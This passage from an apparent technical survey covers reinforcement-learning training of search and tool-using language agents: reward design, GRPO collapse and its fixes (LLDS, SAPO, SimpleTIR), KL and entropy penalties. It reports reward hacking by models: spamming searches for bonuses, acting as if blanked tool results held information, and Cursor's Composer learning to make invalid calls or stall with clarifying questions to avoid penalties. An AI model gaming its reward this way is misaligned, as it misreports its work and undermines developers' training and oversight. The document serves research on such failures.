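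Proof-of-Use discourages the policy from ignoring search results, but its reward also favours searching on questions the policy can already answer. Late in training, when correctness has almost all the weight, a correct answer without any tool call earns about 0.33, because the citation and sensitivity scores are both 0. A wrong answer with valid citations and a sensitivity score of 0.7 earns 0.57.

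Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with web search, a web browser, and tools for searching local documents and a knowledge graph. They compared it with DeepResearcher+, their retrained version of an existing agent, which had the same tools but only the usual rewards for format and correct answers. The table gives averages over the seven question sets.

| Training | Token F1 | Accuracy according to a language-model judge |
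|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher+ | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation of examples only | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 57.2% | 67.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use model learned from examples written by GPT-5. The middle row shows that these examples alone don't explain its accuracy. They may still have given reinforcement learning a better starting point, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same examples and then with the usual rewards.

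DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser. Ma and colleagues treat this imbalance as a sign of tool-call hacking. The imbalance alone is weak evidence, since an agent may use one tool heavily because it works best.

In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the tool's results with the single word "content". In the published example, DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use model rejected the result and tried another tool. They say they saw this contrast consistently, but give no rates.

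They also added an irrelevant tool when testing the agents on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9% to 31.8%, while the Proof-of-Use model's fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. Training without the support score was unstable and often collapsed in the later stages. Testing two steps per rollout for sensitivity instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result, but required more computation.

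## Training collapse and the changes that prevent it

A training run can collapse even when the reward is a plain exact match and the policy isn't exploiting anything. The problem is then in the update, which turns rewards into new token probabilities. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of search agents, lists the usual signs: the reward drops gradually or suddenly, responses become invalid, and gradients explode, making single updates far too large. According to the survey, PPO and GRPO are often stable when a model answers in one turn, but not when it takes several. Most remedies change the loss or the choice of rollouts rather than the reward.

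### Wrong rollouts that drag down correct ones

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two rollouts in which a Search-R1 policy was asked who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, the Australian rugby league competition. Both rollouts searched for the winner in similar words and got largely the same passages, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and scored 1, while the other answered "North Queensland" and scored 0. GRPO therefore made one search more likely and an almost identical one less likely.

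In the first section's group of two correct and three wrong rollouts, these effects seem to cancel, because 2 × 1.22 − 3 × 0.82 is about zero. But the effect of an update also depends on how confident the policy was. If a token had probability $p$, the update changes its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $A(1-p)$, so unlikely tokens move more. Suppose a word in the query had a probability of 0.6 in the correct rollouts and 0.3 in the wrong ones, which were phrased more oddly. The total is then

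$$2(1.22)(0.4)-3(0.82)(0.7)\approx-0.75.$$

The network represents the two contexts almost identically, so the word becomes less likely in both. As a result, the correct rollouts lose probability even though their advantage is positive.

Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*, meaning that training fails to raise the probability of correct rollouts or even lowers it. Their theorem gives the same two conditions as the example, namely that the wrong rollouts have low probability and that their internal representations are close to those of the correct ones. Long wrong rollouts worsen the effect because they contribute more tokens. In another pair, about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the correct rollout made one search and answered "Sam-I-Am". The wrong one first produced a long stretch of gibberish, and every improbable word in it added to the negative update.

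The process feeds on itself. As the policy becomes less confident, its tokens become less likely, which makes the next updates larger. Deng and colleagues describe three phases in a run on NQ:

1. At first, the reward rises but the probability of correct rollouts hardly changes.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability falls slowly. The reward still rises and the gradients look normal.
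3. After about step 120, the probability drops sharply, the gradients surge, the reward starts to fall and training collapses.

To check whether the updates themselves were responsible, researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at several points in training, applied a single GRPO update for one question, measured the change, and reset the model before the next question. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered the probability of the correct rollouts on more than half of the questions. The sample was small because it included only those of the first 50 training questions that had both correct and incorrect rollouts.

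By step 140, about 60% of incorrect rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout's first search. The policy had learned to write good opening queries, but GRPO was penalising many of them because they appeared in incorrect rollouts.

The frequency of valid searches and the length of the responses stayed almost constant until this collapse, so it was not search spamming. Entropy, which the next section covers, rose sharply over the same period. In Verma's run with an F1 reward, by contrast, redundant searches did precede the collapse. Monitoring only the number of searches would have given no warning in Deng and colleagues' runs, and monitoring the reward would have given one only late.

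### Penalising the loss of probability

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that penalises the policy when good rollouts become less likely. For token $k$ in turn $t$ of rollout $i$, let

$$\Delta_{i,t,k}=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t,k})-\ln\pi_{\theta}(y_{i,t,k}),$$

which is positive if the token has lost probability since the rollout was written. The new term is

$$L_{\text{LLDS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{k}\Delta_{i,t,k}>0\Big]\sum_{k}\max(0,\Delta_{i,t,k}),$$

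and the total loss is $L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{LLDS}}$. The sums cover only rollouts whose advantage is zero or positive, and $N$ is the number of tokens the policy wrote in them. The bracket is 1 if the turn as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise.

For example, if a turn has three tokens with $\Delta$ values of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05, the sum is 0.25. The turn has therefore become less likely, and the two tokens that became less likely add 0.35 to the penalty. If the middle value were −0.50, the sum would be −0.15. The turn would then have become more likely overall, so there would be no penalty, even though two of its tokens had become less likely. The policy can therefore still reword a query without penalty, as long as the query as a whole doesn't become less likely.

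The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to prevent collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on NQ and HotpotQA, plain GRPO collapsed near step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training remained stable through step 500, where the plot ends, and Deng and colleagues say it can continue well beyond that. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models they tried, and LLDS prevented the collapse in each case.

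Runs last longer when the LLDS term has a larger weight, which is good evidence that the falling probability helps cause the collapse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LLDS also limits changes to the policy more generally. Rollouts with an advantage of zero include those from groups in which every answer was wrong, so the term preserves some failed behaviour too. Another restraint of similar strength might have worked as well.

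Penalising each turn separately worked slightly better than the alternatives. When Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on NQ alone, average EM was 0.332 when they applied the test to each turn, 0.323 when they applied it to the whole rollout, and 0.321 when they used no test and counted every token that lost probability.

#### From one search to several

LLDS stabilised the 3-billion-parameter base model, but the model still searched exactly once per question. A variant called LLDS-MA gives the tokens of the final answer a smaller weight in the penalty:

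$$\beta=\min\left(\frac{V}{2},\,1\right),$$

where $V$ is the current average number of valid searches per question. While the model searches once, its answer tokens count half. Once it averages two searches, they count fully.

A likely explanation is that full LLDS preserves the whole routine of earlier correct rollouts, including answering right after the first search. With weaker protection for the answer, the policy can more easily search again at that point. The number of valid searches rose above two per question. The table gives average EM for this model and for a Llama model of the same size that hardly learned to use search under plain GRPO. The Qwen baseline is the published Search-R1 result, a choice discussed in a later section.

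| Model and training | Three general sets | Four multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 0.472 | 0.191 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LLDS | 0.520 | 0.240 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LLDS-MA | 0.530 | 0.372 | 0.440 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 0.305 | 0.142 | 0.212 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LLDS | 0.532 | 0.255 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LLDS-MA | 0.538 | 0.343 | 0.427 |

Nearly all of LLDS-MA's additional gain is on multi-hop questions, where a second search is useful. The only reward is still for a correct answer, so LLDS-MA doesn't reward empty calls the way a bonus per search would.

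### Importance ratios that fall towards zero

The importance ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO objective measures how much a token's probability has changed since the policy generated the rollout. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Search-R1 run these ratios stay near 1 at first and later drop sharply. The reward in that run rises and then deteriorates.

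They attribute the collapse to the way GRPO treats tokens in correct rollouts whose probability has fallen. Clipping doesn't affect these tokens because, in correct rollouts, it only limits how far a token's probability can rise. The objective still pushes their probability back up, but the strength of the push is the advantage times the probability ratio, $A\rho$, so it weakens as the probability falls. With an advantage of 1.22, the strength is 0.98 at a ratio of 0.8 and only 0.06 at a ratio of 0.05.

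Their method, SAPO (Search Agent Policy Optimization), adds a term to the objective for each token:

$$\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\rho<\tau,\ A>0]\,\log\rho.$$

The logarithm is negative when $\rho$ is below 1, so the term penalises lost probability. The strength of its pull stays at $\gamma$ however small $\rho$ becomes, so it adds proportionally more when $\rho$ is small. With $\gamma=0.1$, the total pull rises from 0.06 to 0.16 when $\rho$ is 0.05, but only from 0.98 to 1.08 when $\rho$ is 0.8. Li and colleagues describe the term as a KL penalty relative to the older policy. Unlike the usual KL penalty, it doesn't tie the policy to the model as it was before training.

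The SAPO paper describes the threshold $\tau$ as a test for excessive shifts, but its default is 1.0, so the penalty applies as soon as a token loses any probability. With that setting, SAPO is almost the same as LLDS. Since $\log\rho = -\Delta$, both methods penalise $\max(0,\Delta)$ on tokens from correct rollouts. The main differences are that LLDS first checks whether the whole turn has become less likely, and that it also covers rollouts with an advantage of zero. Two groups with different explanations for the collapse arrived at nearly the same loss term, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

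Average EM fell from 0.442 with a threshold of 1.0 to 0.425 with 0.8 and 0.418 with 0.6, which suggests that reacting to small losses early helps. The results below are from a comparison in which every run used the same 3-billion-parameter model, an F1 reward and 300 training steps.

| Training | Average EM |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.388 |
| With the penalty on every token | 0.398 |
| Only on tokens that lost probability | 0.417 |
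| Only on such tokens in correct rollouts (SAPO) | 0.429 |

In the main results, SAPO scores 0.442 and the published Search-R1 model scores 0.336, a gain of 10.6 points. The table is a fairer test and shows a gain of 4.1 points. The gain from each added condition is uncertain, because SAPO scored 0.429 in the table and 0.442 in the main results, a difference about as large as each of those gains.

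Li and colleagues' account of the collapse is less convincing than their remedy. They say that vanishing ratios freeze the policy, but a frozen policy would keep its current accuracy. Their formal definition of drift also multiplies the ratios of all tokens in a rollout, whereas GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. In a rollout of 500 tokens with a ratio of 0.99 each, the product is below 0.01 even though no token's probability has changed much.

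Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleTIR* that the clip doesn't limit the ratio from above in a wrong rollout. If a token had a tiny probability when the policy wrote it, a small change elsewhere in the network can multiply that probability many times, and the negative update grows by the same factor. Updates from correct rollouts can therefore shrink while those from wrong ones explode, which would explain why Li and colleagues report vanishing updates and Deng and colleagues report exploding ones. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent called ROME, addresses the exploding updates by capping the ratio on failed rollouts. Its method trains on successful rollouts by imitation, weighted by their return. According to the report, without a cap, large numbers of failed rollouts shift probability onto useless tokens until the policy collapses.

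### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Even before the first update, the policy that generates a rollout may differ slightly from the one being trained. Most systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) warned that this mismatch can start a vicious cycle that ends in collapse, especially when training agents.

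Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement. If the training engine gives a token probability $p$ and the inference engine gives it $q$, the exact correction multiplies the token's update by $k=p/q$. They show that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 10, a severe disagreement. If $p$ is 0.5, the correction is 5.5, but if $p$ is 0.99, it is only 1.09. The same numerical error thus matters far more for tokens the policy was unsure about.

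Exact correction is unbiased, but a few huge values of $k$ can dominate an update. The common remedy is to cap $k$ at a fixed value. With a cap of 2, the first correction in the example shrinks to 2 and the second stays at 1.09, although the disagreement was equally severe in both cases. Yu and colleagues use the cap $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which falls as the confidence $p$ rises. With $\lambda=1$, the two corrections become 1.5 and 1.01. On three models and five maths benchmarks, this cap gave the best average score among the methods they compared. Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself, for example by running both engines in a more precise number format.

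All three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts are selected, which produces the extreme disagreements. Yu and colleagues also measured an ordinary dense model for comparison, and its disagreement stayed close to zero. Most of the search agents discussed so far are dense models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so mismatch probably contributes less to their problems.

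*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports, however, that the disagreement varies as training changes the weights and that smaller updates suppress it, so the paper recommends adjusting the learning rate. If so, mismatch could also appear late in a run as a result of a decline that began for another reason. Deng and colleagues argue that mismatch can't be the root of the problem because it doesn't explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO. The objection is reasonable, but training with PPO can also collapse, as Xu and colleagues found.

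### Confused tool-call markers

A policy can also lose the ability to make a valid call. Tool calls depend on a few special tokens, such as those that open and close a call or end the model's turn. If the policy misplaces them, the software can't execute the call, even if its content is good.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, studied this in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model serves a user over several turns with a set of software functions. A rollout earned a positive reward only if the model completed the whole interaction. The researchers sorted the outputs into four states:

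- A healthy tool call has matching markers and valid content.
- A healthy response is ordinary text that ends properly.
- A polluted output contains stray or incomplete markers, such as a call that opens in the middle of a sentence and has no content.
- A collapsed output consists of little more than the marker that opens a call and the marker that ends the turn.

Most of the Qwen2.5 model's outputs were normal at first. Fragments of tool markers then began to appear in ordinary replies, and finally the empty pattern became dominant. This pattern is a completely empty call, but unlike the placeholder code in DeepEyesV2, it earned no reward.

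Training damaged the model's ability to write tool calls in one format but left its underlying skill with tools about the same. Hao and colleagues tested the model on ACEBench, a different set of tool tasks. It scored 0% in the format used for training but 24.8% in another format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%.

The paper shows that the probability of these markers surges but doesn't derive why. One plausible cause is the shortage of successes. The untrained Qwen2.5 model completed only 3.5% of the test tasks, so most rollouts in training probably failed. Negative updates lower the probability of what the policy wrote without showing it what to write instead, so the freed probability moves to other tokens, which could include these markers. This explanation would match the warning about useless tokens in *Let It Flow*.

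Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding correct examples. The table gives average scores over the four parts of BFCL-V3.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of examples | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with correct rollouts added to the groups | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with hints while writing rollouts | 0.0% | 0.8% |
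| GRPO alternating with solutions to failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, with written reflections on past rollouts | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Imitation alone improved both models. Of the methods that include reinforcement learning, only the last two, which alternate it with imitation, improved both. In these two, the share of reinforcement learning grows over time, and whenever every rollout for a task fails, the correct solution goes into the next round of imitation. Imitation keeps training the policy on examples of where the markers belong, which a score of 0 or 1 doesn't indicate. A single round of imitation before reinforcement learning was enough for the Qwen2.5 model, but the Qwen3 model still collapsed later.

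The methods that mixed correct rollouts or hints directly into GRPO failed. The update treats the added text as the policy's own output, even though the policy would be very unlikely to write it from the plain prompt. Hao and colleagues found that the policy then moved away from its starting point much faster. CARE-PO also adds a recorded success to each group and works, but the smallest model it was used on has 4 billion parameters. Model size or starting skill may explain the difference.

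Imitation can make a model worse at using tools. On ACEBench in the training format, the model with reflections scored 25.8%, less than the untrained model's 31.6%. In the other format it scored 12.0%, and the model trained by imitation alone scored 0% because it had learned one format so thoroughly that it couldn't use another. This may not matter for a search agent that always runs in the same software, but it would for one that has to work with new tools.

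The same kind of failure occurs in agents trained for research. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B often collapsed into producing malformed tool calls after about 40 steps, which crashed the training.

### Dropping rollouts with empty turns

Another remedy is to leave damaged rollouts out of the update. Xue and colleagues train models to solve maths problems with Python over several turns. Text returned by a tool is often unlike anything the model would write, and the model's next turn then contains more improbable tokens. That turn becomes part of the context for the following one, so the text can degenerate further with each turn.

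They derive how strongly a token affects the update. Apart from the advantage, the ratio and the averaging over tokens, the size of the gradient on the logits is

$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_{j}P(j)^2},$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the token $c$ that the policy wrote and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the policy writes one that has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.14. If it writes one with a probability of 0.01, the result is 1.40, ten times as much. Improbable tokens therefore produce large updates even before their ratios change.

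SimpleTIR masks any rollout that contains a *void turn*, a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, so none of the rollout's tokens affect the policy. Void turns typically contain half-finished code or repetitive text, or end too early. Masking the whole rollout also keeps good early turns from being penalized for later failures.

The table gives the best scores that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached within 1,000 updates.

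| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Masking the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Masking the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stopping at a void turn, but training on the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Masking rollouts with void turns (SimpleTIR) | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The fourth row shows that ending a rollout at the void turn is not enough, and that the rollout must also be excluded from the loss. Masking individual improbable tokens also did little, perhaps because the rest of the failed rollout, including its good turns, stays in the loss. These results are for code and maths. In a search agent, the equivalent of a void turn would be one with neither a complete query nor an answer. The Search-R1 software responds to such a turn with a request to rethink.

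#### When dropping failures teaches the model to fail

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), the developers originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

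In SimpleTIR, by contrast, training on the failures did harm and dropping them helped. The calls were broken for different reasons in the two cases. Composer learned to make broken calls in response to the filter, whereas SimpleTIR's void turns were mostly accidents that occurred as the text degenerated. The SimpleTIR model's accuracy kept improving, so it was unlikely to be producing many void turns to escape penalties.

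GRPO's baseline offers some protection against this exploit. If the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the baseline is about 0.4, and an honest attempt has an average advantage of zero, the same as a discarded one. Breaking a call at the start gains nothing. But the policy learns more as the rollout proceeds. Suppose its first search fails and its chance of success drops to 10%. Before rescaling, the expected advantages of its two options are

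$$\begin{aligned}
\text{continue honestly:}&\quad 0.1-0.4=-0.3\\
\text{break a call, rollout discarded:}&\quad 0
\end{aligned}$$

so the filter favours breaking the call. If the broken rollout counts as a failure, its advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and continuing is better. With a baseline that averages over many different tasks, the policy could gain by breaking calls from the start on every hard one. Jackson and colleagues don't describe their baseline, but a real user's request normally gets a single attempt, so a separate baseline for each task would be hard to compute.

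Composer also learned to avoid risky edits without making invalid calls. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. The rate of edits fell until the developers noticed the trend and changed the reward. The design of the reward, like the discarding of rollouts, can therefore make inaction safer than trying.

#### When filtering is safe

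Filtering is safest when the policy can't cause the event that triggers it. A search server crash isn't evidence about the policy, and the policy can't learn to crash the server to avoid a bad score. But the policy writes its own queries, so it could learn to write malformed ones to avoid a bad score if those are filtered.

It is also fairly safe to drop groups in which every rollout has the same score, since their advantages are zero anyway. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, do this with a 7-billion-parameter search agent, and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong answers. They also replace the separate ratios of the tokens with a single one for the rollout, the geometric mean:

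$$s_i=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\log\rho_{i,t}\Big).$$

If one token in a rollout of 100 has a ratio of 20 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 1.03, so one extreme token can't dominate the update. Versions with separate token ratios collapsed. The version with the single ratio but no filter didn't collapse, but its reward levelled off at a lower value than with the filter. In these runs, the single ratio seems to have kept training stable, and the filter seems to have raised the reward it reached.

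When a rollout fails because of a mistake within the policy's control, a designer can remove its tokens from the update but keep its score in the group's statistics. *SynPlanResearch-R1* does this with rollouts that fail only because they reach the limit on tokens or turns. Suppose four rollouts are correct and a fifth runs out of turns. With the fifth rollout's score of 0 included, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.5, which makes finishing more likely. If the fifth rollout were left out of the statistics too, every advantage would be zero.

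This preserves some incentive to finish without training the network on the damaged text. But the unfinished rollout gets no direct penalty, so after a failed search the policy may still do better by stalling, for example by searching until the turns run out, than by risking a wrong answer. A designer who uses such a mask should track the share of masked rollouts, especially on hard questions, and count them as failures if that share starts to rise.

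## What KL penalties and entropy control can restrain

KL penalties and entropy control limit how the policy's token probabilities can change, whereas dropping or masking rollouts controls what the policy learns from. The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and entropy control keeps it from becoming too certain or too random when choosing tokens. Neither depends on whether a search was useful, so they can restrain wasteful searching only indirectly.

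### The best policy under a KL penalty

The simplest way to see what the penalty does is to work out which policy it favours in the end. For one question, let $r(y)$ be the reward of rollout $y$. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each rollout's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

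$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is exact if the search engine always returns the same passages for the same query. The odds between two rollouts $a$ and $b$ are then

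$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose two rollouts give the same correct answer, but one contains a redundant search. Both earn the same reward under exact match (EM), so the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps their odds as they were in the reference model. If the reference model produced the rollout without the redundant search four times as often, the optimal policy does too. The penalty can therefore reduce redundant searching that increased by chance during training, but it can't remove redundant searching that the reference model already did.

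Suppose a bonus gives the wasteful rollout 0.01 more reward than the frugal one. With $\beta=0.001$, the value in both Search-R1 and ReSearch, the wasteful rollout's odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even if the reference model wrote one wasteful rollout for every 1,000 frugal ones, the best policy would write 22 wasteful ones for every frugal one. The penalty is too small to prevent this, because making such a rare behaviour almost universal produces a KL divergence of about $\ln 1000=6.9$, which $\beta$ scales to 0.007, less than the bonus.

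The table shows how much the odds grow for other values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | 0.01 more reward | 0.1 more reward | Correct instead of wrong (1 more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

A $\beta$ of 0.1 nearly neutralises a bonus of 0.01 and still strongly favours correct answers, but it also limits what the policy can learn. If the reference model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, multiplying the odds by 22,000 raises the success rate to only about 2%. A bonus of 0.1 for each of three searches would still multiply the odds by $e^{3}$, or about 20.

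GRPO weakens the penalty further because it rescales the rewards but not the penalty. In the earlier example with five correct rollouts and a small bonus per search, the rollout with extra searches got an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5, regardless of the bonus's size. The penalty then has to counteract a difference of 2.5 rather than 0.01.

Real training runs stop long before they reach the best policy, so the KL penalty can still slow a hack down. But it offers no resistance until the policy has moved away from the reference model, because its gradient is zero while the two are identical.

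### What happens when researchers keep or drop the penalty

Jin and colleagues saw GRPO collapse with a KL penalty in place ($\beta = 0.001$). Runs with more rollouts per question learned faster but were more likely to collapse. The researchers' 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.410 EM with one rollout per question (which turns GRPO into plain REINFORCE), 0.363 with three, and 0.350 with five. For collapsed runs they tested the last usable checkpoint, which may partly explain the lower scores.

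A penalty of this size is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. These experiments don't show whether a larger penalty would prevent it, or whether this one helps at all, because $\beta$ was the same throughout. They also don't isolate the penalty's effect on search spamming. Measuring that effect would require training otherwise identical agents with different values of $\beta$ and counting their searches.

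More direct evidence comes from other multi-turn tasks, and it doesn't favour the penalty. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on a gambling task, two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake) and a simulated online shop. They found that removing the KL term raised the success rate and prolonged the stable part of training, as did allowing larger increases in token probability. These results may not carry over to search, because most of the models had only 0.5 billion parameters and the puzzles have far fewer possible actions than a search engine has possible queries.

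*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, suggests why the penalty might do harm. The researchers sorted training prompts by how much the rewards varied between rollouts. The gradient from the rewards shrank as this variation fell, but the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, only these terms still change the policy. Such groups are common in search training, on both very easy and very hard questions.

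The choice of reference model may matter too. LLDS, the loss term from the previous section, compares the policy with a recent version of itself instead of the original model, and it did prevent collapse.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail far more badly when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. They consider the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution.

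Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million rollouts, and their average size is 2,000. A policy that makes all these errors a thousand times as common raises its average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. If it instead raises the frequency of all errors above a million to once in a million rollouts, it gains about the same reward with a divergence of about 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy's true utility can be no better than that of the untrained model.

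The catastrophic case can't happen to a search agent with the usual rewards, because EM and F1 lie between 0 and 1, and a limit on turns also limits the total bonus for searching. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it. But a bounded reward can still be hacked. As the odds calculation above shows, a bonus of 0.01 is enough when $\beta$ is small.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the best policy grow without limit. This result offers little reassurance about search agents. Their accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a search bonus isn't independent of accuracy because the same searches affect both. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice.

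Their tests of two open reward models mostly found light-tailed scores. This is somewhat reassuring for agents trained with a learned judge, although judges that grade on a fixed scale can't produce heavy-tailed scores anyway.

### Penalising rare states instead of rare actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers pick a reward because it correlates with their real goal in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter commutes. Designers might similarly add a bonus for searching because rollouts with more searches are more often correct before training, but the correlation may break down once the policy starts to maximise searches.

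They define reward hacking as occurring when training on such a correlated reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the original policy. This definition is stricter than the one used so far. An agent that pads its rollouts with useless searches but becomes more accurate wouldn't count, unless the true reward includes the cost of searching.

Their remedy is a different penalty. Let $\mu_\pi$ describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Training then maximises the imperfect reward $\tilde R$ minus a penalty for unfamiliar states and actions:

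$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the imperfect reward under the reference policy and $c$ is its correlation with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up that takes a different approach to the same problem, restates this formula for $\lambda$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the weight $\lambda$ is 0.40 at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.16 at a correlation of 0.95, so a reward that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs less restraint. Any improvement in this objective guarantees an improvement in the true reward. However, the designer has to estimate the correlation without being able to measure the true reward fully.

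The $\chi^2$ divergence penalises behaviour that was rare in the reference model much more heavily than KL does. The table compares the two penalties for a behaviour that rises to 50% of all rollouts.

| Share in the reference model | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 15.8 |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties based on states with the usual penalties based on action probabilities in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained from human feedback. The state-based penalties led to a higher true reward in all four settings. The usual penalties were sometimes hard to tune, because they either allowed hacking or prevented useful learning.

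Search agents would probably benefit less than traffic control from penalizing divergence in states rather than actions. In traffic control, small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation on the road. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so summing the KL divergence over all tokens already gives the divergence between whole rollouts. The stronger penalty on rare behaviour could still help, but it would also slow the learning of useful searches that the model rarely makes before reinforcement learning.

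### Five attempts to control entropy

A penalty on distance from the reference model doesn't directly control how certain the policy is. Entropy does measure this. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

For a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats if both are equally likely, 0.20 if one has a probability of 95%, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Training tends to lower entropy because every success makes the tokens in that rollout more likely. As the rollouts for a question become more alike, they also earn more similar rewards, and under GRPO the advantages shrink to zero. The policy then stops learning without any visible failure in the run.

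Verma trained five versions of his search agent while trying to prevent this.

| Version | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | Bonus for entropy | Fell with a small bonus, exploded with a large one |
| 4 | Clip-Higher | Fell later |
| 5 | Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov | Oscillated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64 |

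An entropy bonus works like a KL penalty whose reference model assigns the same probability to every token. The best policy under a very large bonus would therefore generate random text. A normal KL penalty avoids this because its reference model generates sensible text.

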